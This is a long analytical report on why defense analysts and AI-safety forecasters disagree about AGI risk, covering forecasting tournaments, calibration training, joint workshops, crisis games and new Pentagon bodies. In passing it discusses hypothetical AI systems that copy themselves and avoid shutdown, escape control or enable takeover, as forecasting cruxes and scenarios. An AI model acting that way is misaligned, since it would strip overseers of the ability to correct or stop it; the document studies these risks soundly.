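People's views can also affect whether they stay in a job. If the employees most worried about catastrophe quit AI companies, the remaining staff will seem calmer than those who left, even if working there changed nobody's opinion. Outsiders who rely on former employees for inside knowledge will then hear mostly from those who were worried. The same could happen in defense, where an analyst who comes to see American AI companies as a greater danger than China may find it easier to move to an AI-safety group than to change what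 her office works on.

People who change employers offer a way to separate selection from incentives. If incentives drive forecasts, a person's forecasts should shift when they move from a company to a nonprofit, or from the Pentagon to a think tank with philanthropic donors. Kokotajlo published detailed scenarios of rapid AI progress before he had shares in OpenAI and after he expected to lose them, which suggests that his beliefs led him to his jobs more than the reverse. RAND would be a good place to look for more cases, because some of its analysts must have worked on both Pentagon-commissioned projects and projects that Tallinn and Open Philanthropy helped fund.

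## What sharing evidence and training can correct

Few defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters will trade jobs, so they will mostly have to settle their differences by sharing what they know and learning to judge uncertainty better. Experiments since 2022 suggest that a little training reduces some common errors. But people who disagreed about whether AI would destroy humanity barely changed their minds, even after two months of discussion.

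### What would remove each kind of disagreement

Two people can give different answers about AGI for at least five reasons, and missing evidence is only one of them.

| Reason | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | One person counts any escaped AI agent as a loss of control, while the other counts only the permanent disempowerment of humanity | Agreeing on what the words mean |
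| Evidence | Only one of them has read a report on smuggled chips | Sharing the report |
| Priors or models | Both know that AI agents broke into a company, but only one takes this as a sign of dangerous goals | Research that tests the models, or waiting |
| Costs of error | Both see a 10 percent chance of disaster, but only one has a low enough threshold to issue a warning | Changing the penalties, or agreeing on which error is worse |
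| Pressure on what people may say | An official privately sees a 30 percent chance but leaves it out of her testimony | Anonymous answers, or protection for people who speak openly |

One reason for disagreement can hide another. In the 2026 surveys, practitioners seemed more worried about losing control of AI than AI-safety leaders did, perhaps only because many practitioners took loss of control to mean a smaller event. People should therefore agree on definitions before they exchange evidence.

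Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure which reasons matter most in public debates about AI. They used transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, which in the paper's latest version run from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models extracted each guest's reasoning, and a third combined the results. The researchers then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the root disagreements, those that did not depend on another.

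About 40 percent of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent facts about the present, 11 percent values, and about 4 percent definitions. Facts about the present made up a larger share of the premises in these arguments, at 39 percent. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether many well-behaved AI systems could repair the damage done by a bad one.

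If defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters disagree in the same way the podcast guests did, exchanging facts about today's AI will not help them much. But the guests are a different group, and definitions probably matter more between the two communities than they did on the podcast. Koçak and colleagues also studied only what people said in public, so their method could not detect opinions that people had good reason to keep private.

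### Why shared evidence can leave people apart

Bayes' rule describes how a new piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose a defense analyst gives a claim about AI a probability of 10 percent and an AI-safety forecaster gives it 50 percent. They then see the same evidence, and both consider it three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The analyst's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 percent. The forecaster's rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, and the gap between them has grown from 40 to 50 percentage points.

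More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring them together, provided that each piece was independent of the others.

| Pieces of evidence | Analyst | Forecaster | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 21 |
| 5 | 96% | 99.6% | 3 |

The analyst always needs two more pieces of evidence than the forecaster to reach the same view. This delay matters little if evidence arrives every month, but it matters a great deal if the third piece would be the disaster.

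This example also assumes they agree on what the evidence means. If the analyst thinks a break-in by AI agents was an ordinary software fault, equally likely whether or not AI is hard to control, she should stay at 10 percent. The forecaster still goes to 75 percent, so the gap becomes 65 points. A more detailed report of the break-in might not change either one's mind, so they need to discuss their models of how AI systems behave.

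A single probability can also hide how little someone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a security think tank at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. Someone who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who counts every possible star will put it at 4/6. A defense analyst who writes only what she can support and a forecaster who looks for everything that could go wrong might differ in the same way, even with identical evidence. They could avoid this if each gave both numbers.

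In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event if they start from the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

The theorem is surprising because the two people don't have to show each other their evidence. Suppose an analyst and a forecaster both start with an estimate of 50 percent. A secret report raises the analyst's estimate to 75 percent, and inside knowledge from an AI company lowers the forecaster's to 25 percent. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they cancel out and both should return to 50 percent.

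But the conditions do not hold here. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful, and that whatever stops people from sharing data may also stop them from learning each other's honest probabilities. Mitre gave senators no probability of losing control of AI, so an AI-safety forecaster reading his testimony would have had no number to learn from. Anonymous surveys provide numbers, but a reader cannot tell which come from people with secret evidence.

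A defender of the theorem could reply that people's priors come from earlier evidence, and that they would agree if they shared that evidence too. This may be true in principle, but most of what an analyst has learned from twenty years of studying arms races is not in a form she could send to anyone.

### Two attempts to bring the sides together

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people who disagreed about AI risk to try to persuade one another. The first attempt ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Roughly half were superforecasters and the rest were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, and earned rewards for accurate predictions and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

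In a forecasting tournament that ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe, the medians were 12 percent and 2.13 percent. Because of their age, these numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Neither group persuaded the other much, and critics suspected that participants had not spent enough time on the arguments or had not met anyone who could explain them well.

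Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this suspicion with a smaller group in April and May 2023 and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, including safety researchers. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. For eight weeks the two sides read background material, debated online and held moderated video calls in pairs. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

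The skeptics and the concerned group discussed the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The discussions did not account for all of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the fact that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

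Each side could summarize the other's best arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. They also agreed on some large questions.

| Question | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI has at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023 | 2045 | 2450 |
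| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Evaluators find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |

The skeptics and the concerned participants disagreed less about whether AI would become very capable than about what would follow, and how soon. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult. The concerned participants reasoned from the fate of large mammals, many of which died out after humans arrived, and trusted long theoretical arguments more than the skeptics did.

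This project's definition of existential catastrophe probably exaggerated the gap. It excluded an AI takeover that left most people alive, which would count as permanent human disempowerment in the 2026 survey of AI-safety leaders. One concerned participant lowered an estimate partly because they had come to think takeover was more likely than catastrophe.

### Looking for evidence that would settle it

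Participants also searched for cruxes, which in this project were questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the danger. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, a reduction of roughly 5 percent. If evaluators did find such an AI, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, still far below 20 percent.

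Part of the reason is that a forecaster's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she is at 0.1 percent, she can expect at most a 10 percent chance of ending up at 1 percent or higher, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.1 percent. To reach the concerned group's initial 25 percent, she would need evidence 333 times as likely to appear if AI were going to cause a catastrophe as if it were not. She is unlikely to expect such evidence within a few years.

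Most people on both sides would not have changed their estimates of the risk of catastrophe if American economic growth averaged more than 4 percent a year until 2030, or if the government required developers to test AI models before releasing them. Two people could therefore debate these popular topics without getting any closer to agreement about the risk.

Concerned participants cared much more about whether respected AI alignment researchers would change their minds. Their median estimate would fall to 6 percent if that happened. The skeptics gave similar weight to whether superforecasters would change theirs. Relying on trusted colleagues in this way is sensible if they change their minds only for good reasons. But if everyone in a community waits for everyone else, outside evidence will have to persuade many of them at once.

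The crux most relevant to defense analysts was war between major powers. The concerned participants' median chance of such a war by 2030 was 11.5 percent. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40 percent if the war happened and about 19 percent if it did not, which gives about 21 percent overall when weighted by the chance of war. If defense analysts convinced them that the chance of war was only 3 percent, the overall figure would fall by nearly 2 points, to between 19 and 20 percent. The calculation is rough, because the medians may come from different people and participants may have treated war partly as a sign of other trouble. Still, that drop is larger than the 1.2 points by which the best crux would narrow the gap between the two sides, and defense analysts know the subject of war well.

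The organizers chose people who already disagreed strongly, so participants with milder views might have moved further. Researchers with opposing views who work together also often fail to agree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that among scholars who had tried such collaboration, about 34 percent said their beliefs had changed, 24 percent said their beliefs had not, and about 41 percent said it was complicated.

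None of these experiments paired defense analysts with AI-safety forecasters. Most of the national security practitioners of 2026 put the chance of extinction below 1 percent, as the skeptics in the 2023 project did, but they may have different reasons. Superforecasters often start from how rarely similar events have happened, while a defense planner may be used to preparing for wars that have never happened.

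### Who proved more accurate

Some of the tournament's questions now have answers, though nobody can score its forecasts about 2100 yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports known outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well overall.

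Experts seem to have done better than superforecasters on AI itself. In 2022, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to the AI progress that then occurred, compared with 9.7 percent for superforecasters.

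This result gives skeptics some reason to listen to AI experts about how fast AI will improve. It is a much weaker reason to trust them about extinction, which also depends on what goals AI systems will have and how governments and companies react. An expert could misjudge both even after predicting every test score correctly. The result also counts against using superforecasters as neutral judges between defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters, at least on questions about technical progress.

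### Two minutes of training for security officials

Training can improve judgment without teaching people any new facts about AI. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 63,130 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, about three quarters of them military officers and the rest civilians. Between 2015 and 2023, the officials took surveys at four military colleges, estimating the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, but some were forecasts.

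The officials were far too confident. Statements they considered 90 percent likely to be true were true only 57 percent of the time, and statements they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" every time. They did know something about the subjects, since the statements they rated more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

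Friedman also found that officials leaned toward false positives, meaning they too readily believed that statements were true. For example, he asked some officials for the probability that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the same question with the names reversed. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent for 244 of them.

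People probably find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, and this could affect surveys about AI too. Practitioners may give a higher chance that AI will operate outside human control if they are asked for it directly than if they are asked for the chance that humans will keep control and their answer is subtracted from 100. If the effect were as large as in Friedman's study, it would add about five percentage points to each answer on average, which would explain only a small part of the practitioners' median of 33 percent.

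To test whether the officials could improve, Friedman randomly chose 689 of them to read an explanation before they started, which took two minutes on average. They read that earlier participants had been badly overconfident and that almost all of those participants would have scored better with less certainty. Those who read the explanation had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not. They improved mostly by being more cautious, and the typical distance of their estimates from 50 percent shrank from 28 to 23 percentage points.

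The random assignment makes this good evidence that the explanation helped. But the improvement was modest, and even the trained officials scored worse on average than someone who always said "50 percent". Each official took only one survey, so the improvement may have faded by the next day. Friedman cites better results from longer training: the Good Judgment Project trained volunteers for an hour and found lasting improvements in their geopolitical forecasts.

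Nobody has shown that sharing evidence or training forecasters improves forecasts about AGI. Friedman describes no questions about AGI. The Good Judgment volunteers could learn from events that happened within months, but someone who predicts AGI for 2032 may wait six years for any feedback.

Friedman suggests that officials treat unlikely outcomes as closer to 40 percent than 10 percent, but this advice also needs care with rare events. It worked for survey statements, a large share of which were true. But it would be absurd for a practitioner to raise her estimate of human extinction from 0.5 to 40 percent on these grounds. The advice could even make some formal intelligence reports worse. The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied were already too cautious, and Friedman thinks their organization's procedures may have overcorrected for their natural confidence.

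### Familiarity with safety research

Some also hope that people would worry more about AI if they knew the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, on how well they knew certain terms and how concerned they were about AI. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

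Many of the experts knew little about safety research. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, although this idea is behind much of the fear that AI systems will seek power. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such terms. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

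Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample from a single AI-safety fellowship, which probably attracted people who were both concerned and well read.

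Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted answered, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond. The survey also measured familiarity with terms rather than understanding of the ideas. About half of the experts agreed that advanced AI would develop drives toward self-preservation, even though most knew little or nothing of the term safety researchers use for this argument. The safety researchers also knew less than the others about some standard machine learning concepts. A skeptic could use that result to claim, with equally little justification, that ignorance of machine learning causes alarm.

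Field's reading experiment is a better test of whether familiarity causes concern. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random: an extract from *Situational Awareness*, a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies in general, or an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also read for less than five minutes, which is too little time to become familiar with a subject.

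The skeptics in the 2023 project had far more time. They read essays on AI risk, questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and could explain instrumental convergence in their own words by the end. Their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. They had entered the project as firm skeptics, so people without a settled opinion might react differently. That group may include many defense analysts, whose training gives them little reason to form an opinion about misaligned AI.

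## Exchanges between the two communities and what they have changed

Defense analysts who have no settled opinion about misaligned AI are more likely to form one at a meeting, in a crisis game or on a joint project than in an eight-week debate. Such exchanges have produced agreed recommendations and at least one working safeguard. But apparently nobody has checked whether the exchanges changed what participants expect from AGI.

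| Exchange | What the defense side brings | What the AI side brings | Cause of difference it could reach | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint books and meetings | Knowledge of rival governments | Knowledge of how AI systems fail | Training, definitions | Apparently none |
| Crisis games | Experience of how officials decide | Ideas about how AI might develop | Training | Apparently none |
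| Joint testing | Secret knowledge of weapons | Models and engineers | Information | Accuracy of one safeguard |
| Staff exchanges | Analysts and officers | Time inside a company | Training, information | Apparently none |

### Writing and meeting together

The 2025 collection on the AGI race had editors and authors from several backgrounds. Michael Horowitz, one of its editors, is a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, according to the author note in his *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* Mitre and colleagues hoped the papers would strengthen ties between the intellectual communities interested in AI and international security, though only one of the five papers, by Brundage, came from the AI industry's side.

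The editors did not ask the authors to agree on what AGI, a race or stability meant, and they printed the papers largely as submitted. This preserved real disagreements, but it also meant that no author had to answer another. The editors did compare Kreps's case for speed with Brundage's case for caution, and suggested that the choice depends partly on whether competition makes countries and companies less open. That question needs a date and a measure to be testable. Kreps and Brundage could, for example, each forecast whether the leading AI companies will publish more safety test results in 2028 than they did in 2026.

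The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a larger meeting, held in the U.S. Capitol in September 2025. About 80 people from government, security institutions, universities, companies and civil society attended, including two members of Congress. The Future of Life Institute was a partner and paid for the meeting.

Speakers at the meeting defined AGI in three different ways. One described millions of programmers limited only by computing power, which is close to what Mitre had asked the senators about. Another described "deception machines" that would leave governments and armies in a permanent fog of war. A third meant a system that greatly speeds up AI research, which is what forecasters of an intelligence explosion care about most. A planner with the second definition will watch for propaganda, while a forecaster with the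 third will watch the companies' own research. The two could argue at length about whether AGI was close without realizing that they meant different things.

Participants largely agreed on taking "no-regrets" steps, which would be useful whenever AGI arrives. The Federation of American Scientists then listed several options, such as trusted channels through which companies could report incidents, and a government hub for AI risks modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. It did not claim that any individual participant endorsed them. Such agreement is valuable but fairly easy to reach, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 can both support a reporting channel and still disagree completely about whether to slow down.

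A smaller workshop in Ottawa did more to connect the two pictures of AGI. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, invited about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the discussion around three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are near the frontier.

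In two of the five scenarios, AI does not reach AGI. In the other three, superintelligence exists by 2030, and the danger depends on the remaining two uncertainties.

| Can people control it? | Who has it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Two or more rivals | A very fast war between them |
| Yes | A single actor | Global tyranny |
| No | Anyone | An existential threat to humanity |

This is a good design because it puts the fears of defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters on different branches of the same tree. An analyst who thinks uncontrollable AI is unlikely can say so, then discuss how unlikely it is with a forecaster without also arguing about China.

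Cass-Beggs and da Mota draw on both communities in their recommendations too. They suggest arms control between AI powers and agreed rules for sabotage and retaliation, so that neither side escalates by mistake. They also want governments to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable.

However, it is hard to know how much the officials contributed to these conclusions. The organizers chose the scenarios to highlight neglected risks and sent them out in a background paper before the workshop. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final report does not necessarily reflect all their views. The meeting also followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule probably made officials more candid, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether an intelligence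 officer or an AI researcher proposed the limits on AGI.

### Crisis games

Games put people in situations their training did not prepare them for. In RAND's games about a robot insurgency, players faced an opponent with no capital and no ambassador. In the AI Futures Project's games, AI researchers and congressional staffers have to deal with governments that distrust one another. A researcher who plays China's leader may learn why an American promise to slow down is hard to believe.

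A game can be evidence of how well people would respond to a crisis, but not of how likely the crisis is, because the organizers chose it. Suppose an official sees a 2 percent chance that a dangerous AI escapes and assumes that the government would contain it nine times out of ten. She puts the chance of an uncontained escape at 0.2 percent. After watching experienced colleagues lose a day arguing over who is in charge, she thinks they would contain it only four times out of ten. Her estimate should rise to 1.2 percent, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

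Players might also raise the 2 percent just because the escape has become easier to imagine. This is a reasonable worry because Friedman's security officials already tended to be too quick to believe that statements were true.

The best-documented change of mind is Kokotajlo's, which came after players in one of his games suggested AI lie detectors. This shows a benefit of mixing people with different backgrounds, but it is an anecdote about a policy idea and gives little evidence of what players came to expect from AGI.

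Measuring a change in expectations would be fairly simple. Organizers could pick half of the participants at random to give private estimates before the game and the other half to give them afterwards. The main difficulty is the number of players. If individual estimates typically vary by 25 percentage points around the average, the standard error of the difference between two groups of n people is

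25 × √(2/n)

With 15 people in each group, as at a workshop the size of Ottawa's, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 9 points between the groups, and only a difference of around 18 points or more would be unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 in each group, that threshold would fall to about 3 points. RAND has run hundreds of games, so it could probably detect a modest effect if it asked the same few questions each time. Asking participants again six months later would show whether the effect had lasted.

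### Testing AI systems together

The clearest measured result comes from a narrow technical project between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Much of what the NNSA knows about which nuclear physics questions are dangerous is secret, and Anthropic, which knows how people use its models, has to protect their privacy. The NNSA therefore gave Anthropic's staff a list of warning signs they were allowed to see, and Anthropic used it to build a filter that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects like nuclear energy or medicine. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests.

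Each side contributed something the other could not easily get elsewhere, and neither had to reveal everything it knew. But the project concerned people who misuse AI, a danger both communities already take seriously. Even a perfect filter would not help anyone judge whether future AI systems will have goals of their own.

Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test companies' models, sometimes before release, so some officials learn about new abilities before the public does. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The new names may reflect politicians' preferences more than any change in the tests, but they make the institutes' work easier to present to defense officials.

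The companies made further promises in September 2026. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. Its voluntary commitments include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

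Outside evaluators could reduce the advantage of people with inside knowledge. How much depends on who chooses the evaluators and what they may publish. An auditor who would lose a client over a false alarm but suffer little for missing a danger will need very strong evidence before giving a warning. Evaluators who report only to the company they evaluate may make its models safer without telling defense analysts anything.

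### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

In Section 1535 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to study AGI and required the secretary of defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other members named in the act include the deputy heads of the armed services, four under secretaries and the chief digital and AI officer.

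Outside experts have only a limited route onto the committee. The secretary may add representatives of "innovation centers" within the defense innovation ecosystem, and the act defines an innovation ecosystem as a network that includes companies and universities. A university researcher could therefore join, but the act reserves no seat for someone who studies misalignment.

The committee's duties combine both communities' questions. It must analyze forecasts of technologies that could lead to AGI and plan how people would override an advanced system. However, its study of threats covers what adversaries might do with AI, and loss of control appears mainly as a problem of commanders keeping authority over their own systems. The act therefore covers the subject that concerns AI-safety forecasters but reflects little of their reason for worrying about it.

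A bill in the U.S. Congress originally called the committee the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The final act dropped AGI from the name and does not define the term. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM to explain the plan. Members may well find at their first meeting that they disagree about what AGI means, as the speakers in the Capitol did.

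There seems to be no public record that the Pentagon formed the committee on time. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer and a member of the committee by law, testified to a House subcommittee six weeks after the deadline. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes how quickly the military is adopting AI. More than 1.2 million people were using the department's AI platform, which had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. The statement does not mention the committee or AGI. This is weak evidence that the committee had not been formed, since the hearing was about the department's current technology.

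The committee's report to Congress, due by 31 January 2027, should provide better evidence. The deputy secretary has to publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027, about five years before the median dates that practitioners and AI-safety leaders give for AGI.

The Pentagon already knows how to bring technical people and officers together when it wants to use a technology. Stanley credits the success of Project Maven, which began in 2017, to engineers who worked alongside military users. Analysts had been spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and good object-recognition software was of little use until engineers saw how the analysts worked. A similar arrangement for AGI might put a researcher who tests models for deception next to an analyst who assesses foreign threats.

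Representative Pat Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), proposed in June 2026, would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative at the Pentagon. At least half of its technical staff would need graduate education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and staff would spend at least 90 days at leading AI companies or laboratories. All generals and admirals would take a course that covers alignment and control as well as Chinese military AI.

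These measures address both training and information, but some of what visiting staff learned would go out of date quickly. If time horizons double every 131 days, the best models a year after a visit could handle tasks about seven times as long. Knowledge of how companies test models, and of what their employees worry about, should last longer. Harrigan would also require the office to set measurable benchmarks for its work. These could include officers' probability estimates before and after the course, which would provide evidence of a kind the meetings and games lack.

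### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a broader body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the outside participants are David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Neither comes from AI-safety research, although the force is also supposed to consult companies, public interest groups and religious organizations.

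Its most relevant task may be to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. A three-day reporting deadline would have removed most of OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare files, but not the month or more before OpenAI found out.

The force has 120 days to report to Trump. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew whether he could set safety standards or review advanced models. Without that authority, the force could recommend but not require that companies share more.

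In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. AI-safety forecasters reserve almost the same word for AI far beyond human ability, but in a federal document it may now refer to a program that speeds up contract paperwork. Officials who have used such programs for months could reasonably be confused by calls to ban super intelligence.

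The Pentagon's AI office is now the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have since urged the Pentagon to tell the public as much about the office as it did before the change. Outsiders will find it harder to offer their expertise if they don't know what the office is working on.

### Secrecy, pay and distrust

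Security clearances restrict who can take part in the most useful discussions. The United States grants them almost entirely to its own citizens, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign. Researchers who get a clearance may have to accept limits on what they publish, which is a serious drawback for people whose reputations depend on public forecasts. Companies have similar concerns about visiting officials, because a description of an unreleased model could be very valuable to a competitor.

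Each side may be able to get around these problems by preparing a limited piece of information for the other, as with the NNSA's list, instead of opening its files. This works when people already know what they need, but less well for loss of control, where a forecaster might not know which secret report mattered until she had read it.

Pay is another obstacle. Harrigan would require annual reports on vacancies, departures and how Pentagon pay compares with private companies'. Temporary exchanges could help, since an engineer may accept a lower salary for three months but not for ten years. But they create conflicts of interest if the engineer keeps shares in a company that sells to the Pentagon.

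Distrust may be harder to overcome than pay. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon later made agreements with seven other companies for classified work such as planning operations and selecting targets. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports in *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية* that Anthropic was absent because of the dispute.

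Understandably, officials did not want a supplier to decide how the military fights, and Anthropic did not want to sell a system for uses it considered dangerous. But the dispute hurts the exchange of expertise, because it gives the many people at Anthropic who study misalignment fewer chances to talk to the officers who plan classified operations. Other companies have also seen that they can lose access if they insist on a safety limit.

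Some of the distrust comes from misunderstanding. Stanley responded to calls for slower AI development by rejecting "unilateral disarmament," according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. That is a fair objection to the United States stopping alone, but Senator Bernie Sanders had called on Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an international agreement, and the AI Futures Project's plan was for a slowdown that each country could verify. If Stanley talked with either of them, he could still doubt that China would comply, but the argument might at least move to whether inspectors could detect cheating, a subject defense analysts know well.

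### Shared errors and the race

Closer contact could also make forecasts worse. Two independent forecasts are more useful than one because their errors partly cancel out. If people in both communities read the same papers and attend the same meetings, they may start making the same mistakes. Suppose each community's date for AGI is typically wrong by e years, and the correlation between their errors is r. The average of the two dates is then typically wrong by

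e × √((1 + r) / 2)

If each forecast is typically off by 6 years (e = 6) and the two errors are unrelated, the average of the forecasts is off by about 4.2 years. If the correlation between the errors, r, rises to 0.8, the average is off by about 5.7 years, hardly better than either forecast alone. An official who sees both communities name the same year would still feel more confident. This may already be happening, since practitioners and AI-safety leaders give similar dates and both can read METR's results.

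The best response is to share evidence while keeping some independence. Participants could write down their estimates privately before and after a meeting, and organizers could publish both sets. Readers would then know how much participants agreed before anyone spoke. Exchanges can also correct errors that a community could not find by itself. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic's timeline models assume no major war, and defense analysts are better placed than the two forecasters to estimate the chance of one.

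Others worry that working with the Pentagon will draw safety researchers into the race they want to prevent. Harrigan's proposal gives some grounds for this worry, because it would put the staff who study alignment and visit AI companies in the same office that assesses whether the Pentagon should build AGI in its own secret project. An expert hired to explain the dangers of AGI could find that his colleagues mainly want help getting it before China does.

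People can also work with defense officials without adopting the case for racing. Mark Beall, who used to work on AI policy at the Pentagon, warned the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party about two races. He later gave much the same warning in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk at an event held by the AI-safety group FAR AI. His example suggests that people who move between the two communities need not tell each only what it wants to hear.

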